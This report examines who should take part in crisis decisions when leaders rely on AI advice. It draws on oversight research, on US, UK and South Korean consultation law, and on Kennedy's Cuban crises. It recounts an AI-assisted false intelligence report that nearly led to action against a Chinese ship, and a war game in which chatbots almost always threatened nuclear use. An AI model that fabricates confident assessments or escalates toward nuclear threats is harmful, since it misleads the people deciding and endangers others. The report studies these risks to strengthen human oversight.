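# Who Should Be Present When Leaders Use AI Advice in a Crisis

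## What "human in the loop" means when the AI only advises

A president or prime minister who has to respond to an attack, a blockade or a hostage-taking normally calls together ministers, military commanders, intelligence chiefs and lawyers, hears their advice, and chooses. The make-up of that group matters because each member brings information and objections that the others lack. Since late 2022, when chatbots that answer questions in ordinary prose came into wide use, artificial intelligence (AI) has helped produce some of the material that officials prepare for such meetings. Governments deciding who should be in the room must now also consider that perhaps nobody there wrote, or even checked, part of the advice.

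In this report, a *crisis* is a situation in which a leader must make a choice under serious threat, with little time and high uncertainty. The *decider* is the person with legal authority to make that choice. A *participant* is anyone who can hear the deliberation and speak in it, in the room or on a secure line. This excludes silent note-takers and experts whose memos someone else reads out. An *advisory AI* is a system that supplies assessments, options or predictions but cannot carry out the decision, such as a chatbot that estimates how a population would react to an invasion. A missile-defense system that fires without waiting for an order is not advisory.

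*Human in the loop* means that a person must approve an action before it happens. This is a demanding requirement for a weapon that picks its own targets, because without the person the weapon still fires. But when an AI only advises a president, the aircraft stay on the ground until the president gives an order. The leader's approval always meets the requirement, so the requirement can't distinguish a decision where six officials spent an hour scrutinizing the AI's estimate from one where only the leader saw it. It is more useful to ask which people examined the advice before the leader acted on it, and what they were in a position to notice.

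Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Losing the Loop*. Both work at the US National Defense University, though they write in their own names. They define meaningful human involvement as the sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either at the moment of decision or earlier, through authority over the system's design. A leader can always allow or override the AI's advice, but the ability to understand or challenge it depends on what the leader and the people nearby know.

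Annett and Giordano's scale of five levels of autonomy puts advisory AI at the second, where software ranks options and predicts outcomes while humans keep primary authority. At this level, they argue, the ranking starts to frame the problem before anyone deliberates, and the range of choices narrows. If a president's staff takes three options from a model, the president can reject all three and still never hear of a fourth. Annett and Giordano write that early deployments in intelligence and surveillance have already demonstrated this narrowing, but they describe no case, so the claim rests on their judgment.

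### Three routes into the decision

AI can influence a political decision when leaders consult it directly, when staff use it in their preparation, or when it contributes to a report earlier in the process. Different people can examine its output in each case.

In direct consultation, the leader questions the AI system personally. According to an account by an official who was present, published in Time magazine and reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), President Donald Trump asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, in December 2025 how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, then their president. A leader who does this knows that a machine gave the answer, but the ministers who meet the leader the next morning may not, and may mistake the machine's estimate for the leader's own hunch.

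In staff preparation, an adviser uses AI to summarize cables, draft options or rehearse arguments, and then briefs the decider. Intelligence analysts offer an early example. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of them, across 18 US agencies, were using Osiris, a CIA-built system that summarizes unclassified and commercially available material and answers questions about it. Analysts are not political advisers, but both rework the machine's text and present the result, and the decider may credit them with checks they never made.

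With an upstream report, AI has shaped a document several steps before it reaches the decision-maker, who does not know AI was involved. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that a false report prepared with AI led US forces to plan action against a Chinese ship in spring 2026. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

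These differences affect whom to invite. A technical specialist at the table can help with an answer on the leader's screen, but can do very little about a sentence in a printed assessment that nobody thinks to question. The routes can also combine. A leader who asks a chatbot to confirm a briefing that a similar chatbot helped to draft may mistake the agreement for independent corroboration.

### Overseeing a system and taking part in a deliberation

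People who talk about keeping a human in the loop often treat overseeing the AI system and helping the leader decide as one job, but the two require different knowledge.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent account of the first job in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a preprint that grew out of a 2025 seminar on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They separate a task layer, where people use the system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that use. In their medical example, an emergency doctor reads a brain scan with the help of software that flags possible bleeding, while a senior radiologist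 audits the diagnoses.

In a crisis meeting, the task is the leader's decision, and ministers and commanders belong to the task layer. An overseer of the AI needs to know which system produced a claim, what data it had, how the question was worded and where such systems tend to fail. The overseer must also be able to withhold the claim, have the question asked again, or tell the leader to disregard the answer. Someone taking part in the deliberation can be valuable without knowing any of this. An ambassador, for example, can point out that an estimate of public opinion contradicts six months of embassy reporting. To do so, the ambassador needs to know what the estimate was and that it came from an AI, and needs a chance to speak before the leader decides.

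One person can be both user and overseer. Gaube and colleagues treat these as roles, and the radiologist in their example corrects the software's mistakes while using it. But they insist that an organization has to assign oversight to somebody and train that person, so distrusting chatbots does not make a minister an overseer. Naming several overseers is not enough either. When the researchers tried their framework on a hiring process with two formally designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would spread across the pair until neither took it. A meeting of a dozen people has the same weakness on a larger scale if each assumes that someone else has checked.

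### Understanding, authority, time and freedom to object

Gaube and colleagues argue that monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available and the overseer notices them and reads them correctly. Useful signs include a valid confidence estimate, a clash with an outside benchmark, and a mismatch between the conditions in which the system was trained and those in which it is used. A fluent paragraph from a chatbot carries few of these signs, and once an official has pasted it into a standard briefing, it may carry none. Understanding in this sense depends as much on the information the overseer receives as on the overseer's ability.

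Intervening takes authority, skill and willingness. In a crisis, the people with the authority to intervene tend not to be the ones who understand the system. The leader can reject the AI's estimate at any moment but seldom knows enough about the system to see why that might be wise. A specialist who sees the fault may have no standing to interrupt a cabinet meeting. This is the main reason it matters who else is present, even though the leader has the last word. The meeting needs to include the specialist or give someone senior the duty to pass on the specialist's warning.

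Human oversight also requires enough time. Gaube and colleagues count an intervention as feasible only if people can carry it out given its effort, its cost and the urgency of the situation. For example, if the answer is due in ten minutes, a check that takes forty minutes is not a safeguard.

Freedom to object corresponds to what they call willingness, which covers a person's tolerance for risk, their sense of responsibility, and the harm to their reputation from stepping in. In a hospital, stepping in might mean an awkward talk with a colleague, while in a crisis meeting it might mean telling a head of government, in front of others, that a tool the leader admires is wrong about something. Willingness depends partly on character, but the decider largely determines how much people risk by objecting.

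Where these conditions fail, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight becomes symbolic and creates an illusion of control. Responsibility can then fall on overseers who never had the means to prevent the harm. Officials who sat silently through a meeting could later find their attendance cited as proof that humans had reviewed the advice. The framework is an argument built on earlier research and has not been tried in government at this level. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it helps people spot gaps in their arrangements. They acknowledge that it remains hard to measure whether oversight organized this way prevents errors. Military practice appears to lag behind even this. A source familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties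 or friendly fire in AI-assisted targeting, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

### The case for AI advice in a crisis, and the case against

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) made an early statement of both cases in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. They gathered technology and regional experts to consider an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain the likely consequences.

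AI advice is attractive partly because AI can gather and combine information faster than a staff can. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, claimed in November 2023 that it would make commanders' decisions both quicker and better. AI can also offer a longer list of options, which can make a group less likely to fixate on the first one it heard or on the latest piece of news. Chivvis and Kavanagh also saw a use for AI in attacking the group's favored plan. That could break up *groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drift into agreement without critical examination. They add that people have to design and use the system for this purpose. A leader would need to ask it for objections, not only how well the plan will go.

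The workshop gave reason to doubt that AI would save as much time as promised. When offered the assistant, the experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its proposals against the judgment of the people around the table. Because these checks take time, careful people may have to spend a good part of the time that AI saves in a crisis on checking its advice, and only those who skip the checks would save the full amount.

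Skipping the check is dangerous because AI systems sound confident even when they are wrong. Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, suggested treating them as a "crazy, drunk friend" who is capable of insight but prone to making things up, Fortune reported. Haste makes this worse. Some veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and circulate intelligence faster, and several sources said younger analysts in particular trust the tools too readily, according to *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, Știrile ProTV's Romanian account of the CNN report. These are the impressions of anonymous sources, but they match *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

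Deference is the objection most relevant to who attends. Chivvis and Kavanagh argue that if the group believes the system knows best, its members may converge on the machine's view, and even experienced experts may keep quiet. One workshop participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh conclude that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough to stop the AI from "effectively running the show". They also warn that a system is likely to reflect the assumptions of the agency that built it, and the agencies with the most money will probably build the best ones, so AI advice could quietly strengthen the defense department against the diplomats. The advice could therefore favor one department even when every department is present.

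These findings come from a single workshop in which experts stood in for officeholders and the AI assistant was imaginary. They identify ways things could go wrong, but not how often they will.

The setting has changed a great deal since 2024, when Osiris worked on unclassified material. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make AI tools available to roughly 3 million military and civilian personnel at every level of classification, Ynetnews reported. More than 1.3 million had used GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, within five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. The Pentagon's AI chief said in June 2026 that the department had used Grok to support the deployment of forces and the selection of targets in the war against Iran, according to Antena 3's *Înainte de capturarea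 lui Nicolas Maduro, Donald Trump l-ar fi întrebat*, a Romanian report that relies on the Spanish news agency EFE. In a more recent war game at King's College London, chatbots almost always chose to threaten the use of nuclear weapons, Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) noted, but the preprint did not test leaders taking the chatbots' advice.

At the Carnegie workshop, Chivvis and Kavanagh pictured the AI as a visible adviser with a chair at the National Security Council, an assumption that has aged badly. Their experts questioned it hard because they knew it was an AI. A report that staff prepared with AI before the meeting gives the people in the room no such prompt. Chivvis and Kavanagh also thought that prior training and hands-on experience could decide whether AI helps or harms a group of policymakers. The mass rollout since then gives that experience to staff first, and a minister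 in a crisis meeting may rely on their work without having seen the same tool fail.

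## Find out who the law requires to be consulted

A minister can question AI-assisted staff work only if invited to the meeting. The law may require the official who convenes it to invite certain people, and how much it requires varies between countries. A US president is obliged to include almost nobody. British ministers have a strong claim to take part, based on convention. South Korea's constitution requires the president to put certain decisions before ministers, and in 2026 the highest criminal court confirmed that leaving some ministers out was a crime.

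### The United States: a council that advises and a Congress to consult

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 to advise the president and make the departments work together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council*. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title lists its members: the president, the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, and the director of the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The president may add other government officers.

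Under a separate clause, the president "may" designate officers to attend and speak without being members. Congress gave four examples: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US military officer), the director of drug control policy and the national cyber director. Other statutes make the chairman the principal military adviser, and the intelligence director the principal intelligence adviser, to both the president and the council. Those roles do not entitle either of them to attend a particular meeting.

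Subject to the president's direction, the council advises the president, assesses the country's commitments and risks, makes recommendations, and coordinates the response to foreign influence operations "without assuming operational authority". The U.S. Code edition certified in April 2026 keeps the same wording. The statute gives the council no power to make decisions, does not require anyone to convene it, and does not provide for a quorum or a vote. A president who ordered a strike without consulting the council would not breach the statute.

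Congress revises the list when a new kind of threat gets its attention. It added the treasury secretary in 2017, named the national cyber director as a possible invitee in 2021, and gave the pandemic office a seat in 2022. It has not added an official responsible for AI. The president could designate one, but may designate only officers of the US government. That excludes an engineer from the company that built the model, though nothing in the text forbids the president from listening to one.

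Congress also wrote itself into the process with the War Powers Resolution, enacted over President Nixon's veto in November 1973. Section 3, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Consultation; initial and regular consultations*, requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, or into situations where circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The president must then keep consulting regularly until the forces have left or the fighting has stopped.

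This requirement is looser than it sounds, because the president judges when consultation is possible. Section 3 also doesn't specify which of Congress's 535 voting members must be consulted, so a president can telephone a few leaders and claim to have complied. The House committee that reported the bill in 1973 explained that consulting means asking members for advice while the decision is still pending, and that informing them of a decision already made would not count. That explanation is in the committee's report, not in the law.

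Even an attack on US forces does not clearly suspend the president's duty to consult Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015) sets out the policy in section 2(c), which lists an attack on the United States or its forces among the situations in which a president may commit troops. Section 3 requires consultation "in every possible instance" and makes no exception for such an attack, beyond whatever the word "possible" allows.

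Enforcement is weak. A president who reports to Congress under section 4(a)(1) that forces have entered hostilities must withdraw them within 60 to 90 days unless Congress authorizes the operation or extends the time. Presidents have learned to report without citing that paragraph. Of the 168 reports they submitted between 1975 and March 2017, only one cited it, over the seizure of the ship Mayaguez in 1975, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*. Congressional Research Service analysts report that members of Congress who objected to the air war against Yugoslavia in 1999 sued in federal court to make the president comply and failed. A president who skips Congress therefore risks hostile hearings, lost votes and trouble getting money, but so far has not risked a court order.

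### The United Kingdom: convention, Cabinet and COBR

The British prime minister can commit forces under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without an act of Parliament. No statute lists whom the prime minister must consult first. Ministers' claim to be consulted comes from *collective responsibility*, which the Ministerial Code describes. They may argue freely in private, but once the government has decided, they must defend the decision in public or resign. This arrangement fails if ministers have to answer for a decision they had no chance to contest.

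The Cabinet Manual, the government's guide to its working rules, treats Cabinet as the ultimate decision-making body. But the prime minister decides when Cabinet meets and what is on the agenda, and also issues and enforces the Ministerial Code. Decisions by a Cabinet committee bind ministers who are not on it, so a minister can be fully responsible for a decision made in their absence.

In an emergency that other room is often COBR, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. Its membership changes with the emergency, though newspapers write of "Cobra" as if it were a standing committee. The prime minister or the minister for the department in charge chairs it, and the Cabinet Office brings in the ministers, officials, military officers, police and scientists who seem to be needed. The convener can therefore add an AI specialist without changing any law, but can also leave out a minister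 with a strong claim to be there.

Consulting Parliament is also only a convention. In 2011 the government accepted that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate before troops go into action, except in an emergency. Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in April 2018 after a Cabinet meeting but before any Commons debate. She faced angry questions in Parliament afterward but no legal penalty.

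Bypassing colleagues also carries a political penalty. Michael Heseltine, then defense secretary, walked out of Margaret Thatcher's Cabinet in January 1986, complaining that she had refused a proper collective discussion of the rescue of Westland, a helicopter maker. That was not a crisis decision, but it shows that a British minister can resign in protest at being bypassed. Ministers can do so only if they find out that something was left out, which is harder when the omission is a sentence about where an estimate came from.

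### South Korea: a constitutional duty to deliberate

South Korea's constitution and Martial Law Act require the president to have the State Council deliberate before declaring martial law, as the Library of Congress (2024) explains. The council, usually called the Cabinet, consists of the president, the prime minister and the other ministers. Extraordinary martial law allows arrests and searches without a warrant, as well as restrictions on speech, the press and assembly. The president must also act in writing, obtain the countersignatures of the prime minister and the ministers concerned, and notify the National Assembly without delay, according to I-CONnect, a constitutional law blog.

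The law protects ministers' chance to hear the proposal and comment on it before the president acts. It does not require their consent, so the president may still go ahead if every minister objects.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television late on December 3, 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the legislature, of paralyzing the government. Lawmakers got past soldiers and police into the National Assembly and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. Nobody has claimed that AI played any part, but the case is relevant because courts have since examined in unusual detail whom Yoon called to a crisis meeting and whom he did not.

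How the meeting came about is still in dispute. Special counsel Cho Eun-suk argued that Yoon first called in six Cabinet members without planning a formal meeting, and summoned more only after Prime Minister Han Duck-soo suggested gathering a quorum. Yoon testified that he had planned a Cabinet meeting before Han proposed one. Prosecutors charged him with perjury over that testimony and lost in every court. The Supreme Court made the acquittal final on November 26, 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). The judges found only that the prosecution had not proved his testimony false. A presidential official had earlier defended Yoon by asking why he would have waited for a quorum if he had never considered a Cabinet meeting, as Asia Business Daily's *Han Deok-su* reported.

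Sources count the people in the room differently. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Yoon called 11 Cabinet members to his office. The interior ministry also counted 11 participants, but included Yoon and Han, according to Asia Business Daily's *MoIS*. The Constitutional Court referred to the prime minister and nine ministers, which matches the ministry's figure once Yoon is added. The Seoul High Court found that Yoon had either not called nine absent ministers or told them too late.

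Asia Business Daily's *That Night President's 'Notification'... Martial Law Cabinet Meeting Without Minutes* reported the government's account that the meeting began at 10:17 pm and lasted five minutes. The presidential official said more loosely that ministers gathered from 8:30 and met at 10:30.

Han told parliament in February 2025 that "everyone" had objected and raised problems with the plan, according to Reuters' *South Korea's impeached prime minister says cabinet expressed concerns* (2025). Yet several participants, including Han, testified that Yoon had informed them of a decision without inviting discussion. Both accounts can be true if ministers objected in a meeting that was no longer a consultation. The materials the interior ministry obtained contained no summary of anyone's remarks, so the courts had to rely heavily on the memories of participants, some of whom were facing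 prosecution.

### What the South Korean courts held

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025, with all eight sitting justices in favor. It rejected the argument that martial law was too political for judges to review. The justices accepted that Yoon had briefly explained the purpose of martial law to the prime minister and nine ministers at the meeting, but they could not find that a proper deliberation had taken place. According to the unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), Yoon had not told the ministers who would command the martial law forces or given other specifics of the declaration, and they had no opportunity to give their opinions. He had also gone ahead without the countersignatures and failed to notify the National Assembly promptly.

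The flawed meeting was only part of the case against Yoon. The justices upheld five separate grounds for removing him and held that no real emergency justified martial law. In explaining why the breaches were grave enough for removal, they focused on the troops he sent against the National Assembly, the raid on the election commission and the violation of citizens' rights. *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, an essay by Hong, a South Korean judge, likewise focuses mainly on the court's view that a president cannot use martial law as a warning to political opponents. The flawed meeting breached the constitution, but the judgment does not establish whether it would have been enough for removal without the soldiers.

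The criminal courts went further on the question of who was missing. On July 9, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Yoon's conviction for abusing his authority to obstruct ministers in exercising their rights. The Supreme Court of Korea's *대법원 2026. 7. 9. 선고 중요판결 요지* (2026), a summary of that day's main rulings, explains that the State Council exists to make policy careful and coherent and to prevent a president from governing alone. Each minister's part in its deliberations is therefore an official power and a duty owed to the public, and the law protects it as a right. Yoon, who had the authority to convene the council, gave some ministers no notice and notified others too late for them to realistically attend. He thereby actually obstructed that right, as the offense requires.

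The offense is complete when an official abuses authority and thereby blocks a person from exercising a specific right. On that reasoning, a leader cannot defend leaving ministers out by arguing that they would have changed nothing. Late notice can be as bad as none, so when each minister is called matters as well as who is called.

Urgency may still excuse some absences. To decide whether an official abused a power, South Korean courts consider the purpose of the act, whether the circumstances made it necessary and reasonable, and whether the official met the legal requirements. A president who faced incoming missiles and could reach only half the ministers would have a much better case than Yoon, who had hours and faced no such emergency. No court has yet applied the test to such facts.

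The ruling on the absent ministers is final, but Yoon's seven-year sentence also covers other crimes. He falsified the proclamation to hide the lapse and later destroyed it, had a false statement prepared for the foreign press, and used presidential guards to resist arrest. The court's summary does not specify how much of the sentence relates to the absent ministers. Yoon's lawyers expressed "deep regret" and said the justices had not reviewed the case sufficiently. In late November 2026, an appellate court was still considering his life sentence for leading an insurrection.

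Han's case shows that an official who gathers the required ministers can be accused of helping the leader break the law. Prosecutors said that he had proposed a Cabinet meeting to make Yoon's decree look legal. A trial court sentenced him to 23 years in prison, and an appeals court reduced the sentence to 15. On November 19, 2026, the Supreme Court overturned part of that judgment and sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. The majority held that calling ministers to make up a quorum does not by itself prove an intention to help overthrow the constitutional order, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case*. The majority also reasoned that the meeting could not have restrained Yoon, because he went on television as soon as he had his quorum.

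The three dissenting justices argued that Han knew the declaration was unlawful, could foresee that the meeting would become a pretext, and worked only on getting enough people to attend. The vote was 9–3, and the court left in place findings that Han had falsified and destroyed the proclamation and lied under oath, according to an Associated Press story in WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*.

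The majority's view is better for crisis planning, even if the dissenters were right about Han himself. Officials who feared prison for summoning ministers to a meeting that turned out to be a sham would have a reason not to summon them at all. The dissent is still a fair warning that a quorum can make a decision look legitimate when nobody present was able to discuss it.

### What skipping someone costs

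| Who has a claim | Source of the claim | Consequence of skipping them |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Council members | Statute, with no duty to convene | None under the statute |
| US Congress | Statute, "in every possible instance" | Political; the lawsuit over Yugoslavia failed |
| UK Cabinet ministers | Convention | Political, including resignations |
| South Korean State Council members | Constitution and statute, for martial law | Breach of the constitution; criminal liability for the president |

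The South Korean courts dealt with Yoon, who broke the rule, and hardly had to consider whether a flawed meeting makes the decision itself void. The Constitutional Court removed him from office four months after the decree had ended. In a faster crisis, the difference between holding a leader responsible and undoing the decision would matter a great deal, because a ruling about attendance cannot call back aircraft already sent. Legal duties of this kind work mainly by making leaders and their staff careful beforehand, and they can do that only where people expect a court or legislature to check later who attended.

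The strength of the duty to consult also depends on the subject of the decision. South Korea's constitution requires the State Council to deliberate on a list of important matters, including martial law, while the US statute doesn't require any decision to go before the National Security Council. An official therefore needs to look up the rule for the particular decision, since there may be no general rule about national security meetings.

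### What AI law adds

None of these attendance rules mentions AI, and most are decades old. The most detailed rule on human oversight in AI law is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This is close to the conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight.

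The EU AI Act specifies how many people must be involved in only one kind of case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, border control and similar fields. Article 14 does not name any office or rank.

Two further limits keep these duties from applying when leaders use AI advice in a crisis. The act imposes them only for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, and the list does not cover a head of government asking how a neighbor would react to a blockade. The act also excludes AI systems insofar as governments use them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a defense ministry uses a commercial chatbot for those purposes, that use is exempt, but the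 act can still apply to the chatbot's other uses. Removing this exclusion would change little on its own, because advice to leaders would still not be on the list.

US rules come closer to the subject. The Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without clearly warning readers of that. Both rules cover advice as well as action, which is rare, and the second would help a minister who has never seen the tool that produced the briefing. But the framework did not specify which ministers or commanders should receive or discuss the analysis. It rests on presidential direction, so a later president can rewrite or withdraw it without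 Congress. The Trump administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, so officials should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

Laws on attendance do not mention AI, and AI laws do not say who must attend, but general duties to consult can still cover AI advice. South Korea's Constitutional Court faulted Yoon for withholding specifics from the ministers he did call. A lawyer could argue that ministers likewise cannot properly deliberate on an estimate if nobody tells them that a chatbot produced it. A British minister could make a similar argument from collective responsibility. No court has accepted either argument, and the South Korean ruling concerned the contents of a decree, not the source of a forecast.

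US law offers less basis for a duty to disclose the use of AI, since a president who need not convene the council can hardly be required to tell its members about the software. Congress would have to create that duty. For instance, it could require that when a president consults members under section 3, the briefing state whether AI produced any of the assessments behind the proposed action. The rule would not help members whom the president never consults.

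## Choose the other participants by what each must contribute

The law requires only some of the people at a crisis meeting to be there, and in the United States hardly any. The official who convenes the meeting chooses the rest. It is safer to list the jobs the meeting has to do and find someone for each than to invite people by rank, which is quick but can fill the room with ministers who don't know, for example, how old the satellite pictures are. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from two crises over Cuba, in 1961 and 1962, in which President John F. Kennedy consulted many of the same people with very different results.

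### Kennedy's Executive Committee

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. He met fourteen advisers that morning and agreed that the United States would have to bomb the missiles, according to TIME (2020). The advisers worked for almost a week without formal status. On October 22, in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, Kennedy (1962) made them the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm) and ordered daily meetings at 10 a.m.

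Kennedy chaired the group and named twelve other members: the vice president, the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, the attorney general, the director of central intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officials at State and Defense, the ambassador-at-large, the president's special counsel and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Only the vice president and the three secretaries would be council members under today's statute. Kennedy wanted the others for their knowledge, the organizations they ran or his trust in them. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador-at-large, had been ambassador in Moscow, and the attorney general was Kennedy's brother Robert.

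Giving deputies full membership kept each department represented. The *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists Under Secretary of State George Ball among those present on October 23, but not his chief, Dean Rusk.

Kennedy also called in people who were not members, including Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and John McCloy joined all the regular members on October 26, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the file, October 26* (1962). Attendance could change within a day. The Miller Center lists twelve people at one October 27 session in *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) and eighteen at another.

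Advisers did much of the work in smaller groups. University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* describes how, after the first meeting, a Pentagon team studied a quick air strike while Rusk and others at State looked for a way to act without alienating allies. Ten days later, a planning group under Walt Rostow was preparing political and military lines of action side by side, according to the Office of the Historian's *Rough notes of Rostow committee meeting, October 26*.

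Kennedy was sometimes away. On October 19, he kept to a campaign trip in the Midwest while his advisers continued debating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers JFK Campaigns While ExCom Debates Cuba*. People can argue more freely when the leader they want to please is absent, but the leader then has to rely on someone else's account of the argument.

### How the options changed, and what the tapes show

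*Theodore Sorensen's memorandum*, written two days after that first meeting, records who backed which option. Sorensen, the special counsel, wrote that Rusk backed a limited air strike, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, backed a larger one. The main support for a naval blockade came from Thompson and Charles Bohlen, both former ambassadors to Moscow. Sorensen also asked whether a warning letter to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, should come before any military action.

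On October 19 Acheson, Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon and CIA director John McCone still wanted a quick strike. Taylor objected that choosing a blockade meant giving up the strike, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. By then McNamara was the blockade's leading advocate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Within a week Kennedy went from accepting an air strike to ordering a blockade, which left him time to negotiate. He called it a quarantine and announced it on October 22.

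Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. According to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, none of the other participants knew, except possibly his brother Robert. Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library and the first person outside the group to hear the tapes, compares them with Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings* and calls the memoir's account largely fictional. Robert Kennedy presented himself as a voice for restraint, but on the first day he argued for invading Cuba while General Taylor urged caution.

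The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Robert Kennedy spoke against an air strike on October 19, comparing it to Pearl Harbor. Stern accepts that the comparison worried Kennedy but finds that he kept pressing for an invasion. Someone can oppose a surprise bombing and still want a war, so a convener who labels advisers "hawks" and "doves" may misjudge the range of opinion among them.

The tapes also give reason to doubt that a well-chosen group will reach the right answer on its own. On October 27 Khrushchev offered to remove his missiles if the United States removed its own from Turkey. Stern writes that Kennedy's advisers almost unanimously pressed him to refuse, but he secretly accepted. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes a hedged private promise to withdraw the missiles in Turkey later, and finds that some advisers were more flexible than memoirs suggest. Even so, the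 committee's range of views had narrowed by the second weekend, and the president was the one resisting the consensus. Thompson, who had backed the blockade early, was among the most persistent opponents of the trade. A decider who invites an expert gains access to knowledge but still has to test the expert's advice.

### The same advisers in 1961

In April 1961 the Kennedy administration landed a CIA-trained force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's army defeated it within three days. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis compared the planning of that invasion with the missile crisis and described the membership of the two groups as "essentially the same", which would mean that procedure made the difference. This somewhat overstates the overlap, since by October 1962 Kennedy had replaced the heads of the CIA and the Joint Chiefs and brought in Thompson from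 Moscow. But many of the central figures were present for both crises.

In 1961, the CIA officials who proposed the landing also supplied the judgments it depended on: that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was weak, and that he could not put down uprisings. All three were wrong, and Janis found that no adviser had questioned the planners about them. Kennedy asked more skeptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and never asked whether others shared it. Before the decision, he went around the table for votes but did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, an aide whose objections he already knew. Schlesinger had written them in a memorandum but said little in the meetings, and he later reproached himself for it.

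Janis explained this as groupthink. He thought that members of a close-knit group under stress protect one another's confidence and suppress their doubts without quite deciding to, which is different from keeping quiet for fear of punishment. He listed eight symptoms:

- an illusion of invulnerability
- shared excuses for ignoring warnings
- unquestioned belief in the group's morality
- crude stereotypes of the enemy
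- pressure on doubters
- self-censorship
- an illusion that everyone agrees
- "mindguards"

A mindguard is a group member who shields the leader and colleagues from information that might disturb their confidence. Robert Kennedy did this when he took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pressing his objections because the president had made up his mind. Rusk did it by failing to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group: his deputy Chester Bowles, his intelligence chief Roger Hilsman, and Edward Murrow, who ran the government's information agency. An aide who deletes a note saying that a chatbot drafted an estimate would have a similar effect, even if the aide only wanted a tidier page.

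Janis's remedies cover both who attends and how the meeting runs. He advised leaders to withhold their preferences at the start, ask every member to criticize, and welcome criticism of themselves. Outside experts should attend in rotation and challenge the core members, and someone should argue against the majority whenever the group weighs options. He also recommended having separate groups work on the same question and forming subgroups under different chairs. Members should consult trusted colleagues in their own departments, spend time on a rival's intentions, and air remaining doubts at a "second-chance" meeting before the final choice. He acknowledged that these steps could slow a decision when a crisis demands speed, cause anger, and increase the risk of leaks.

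### What survives the criticism of groupthink

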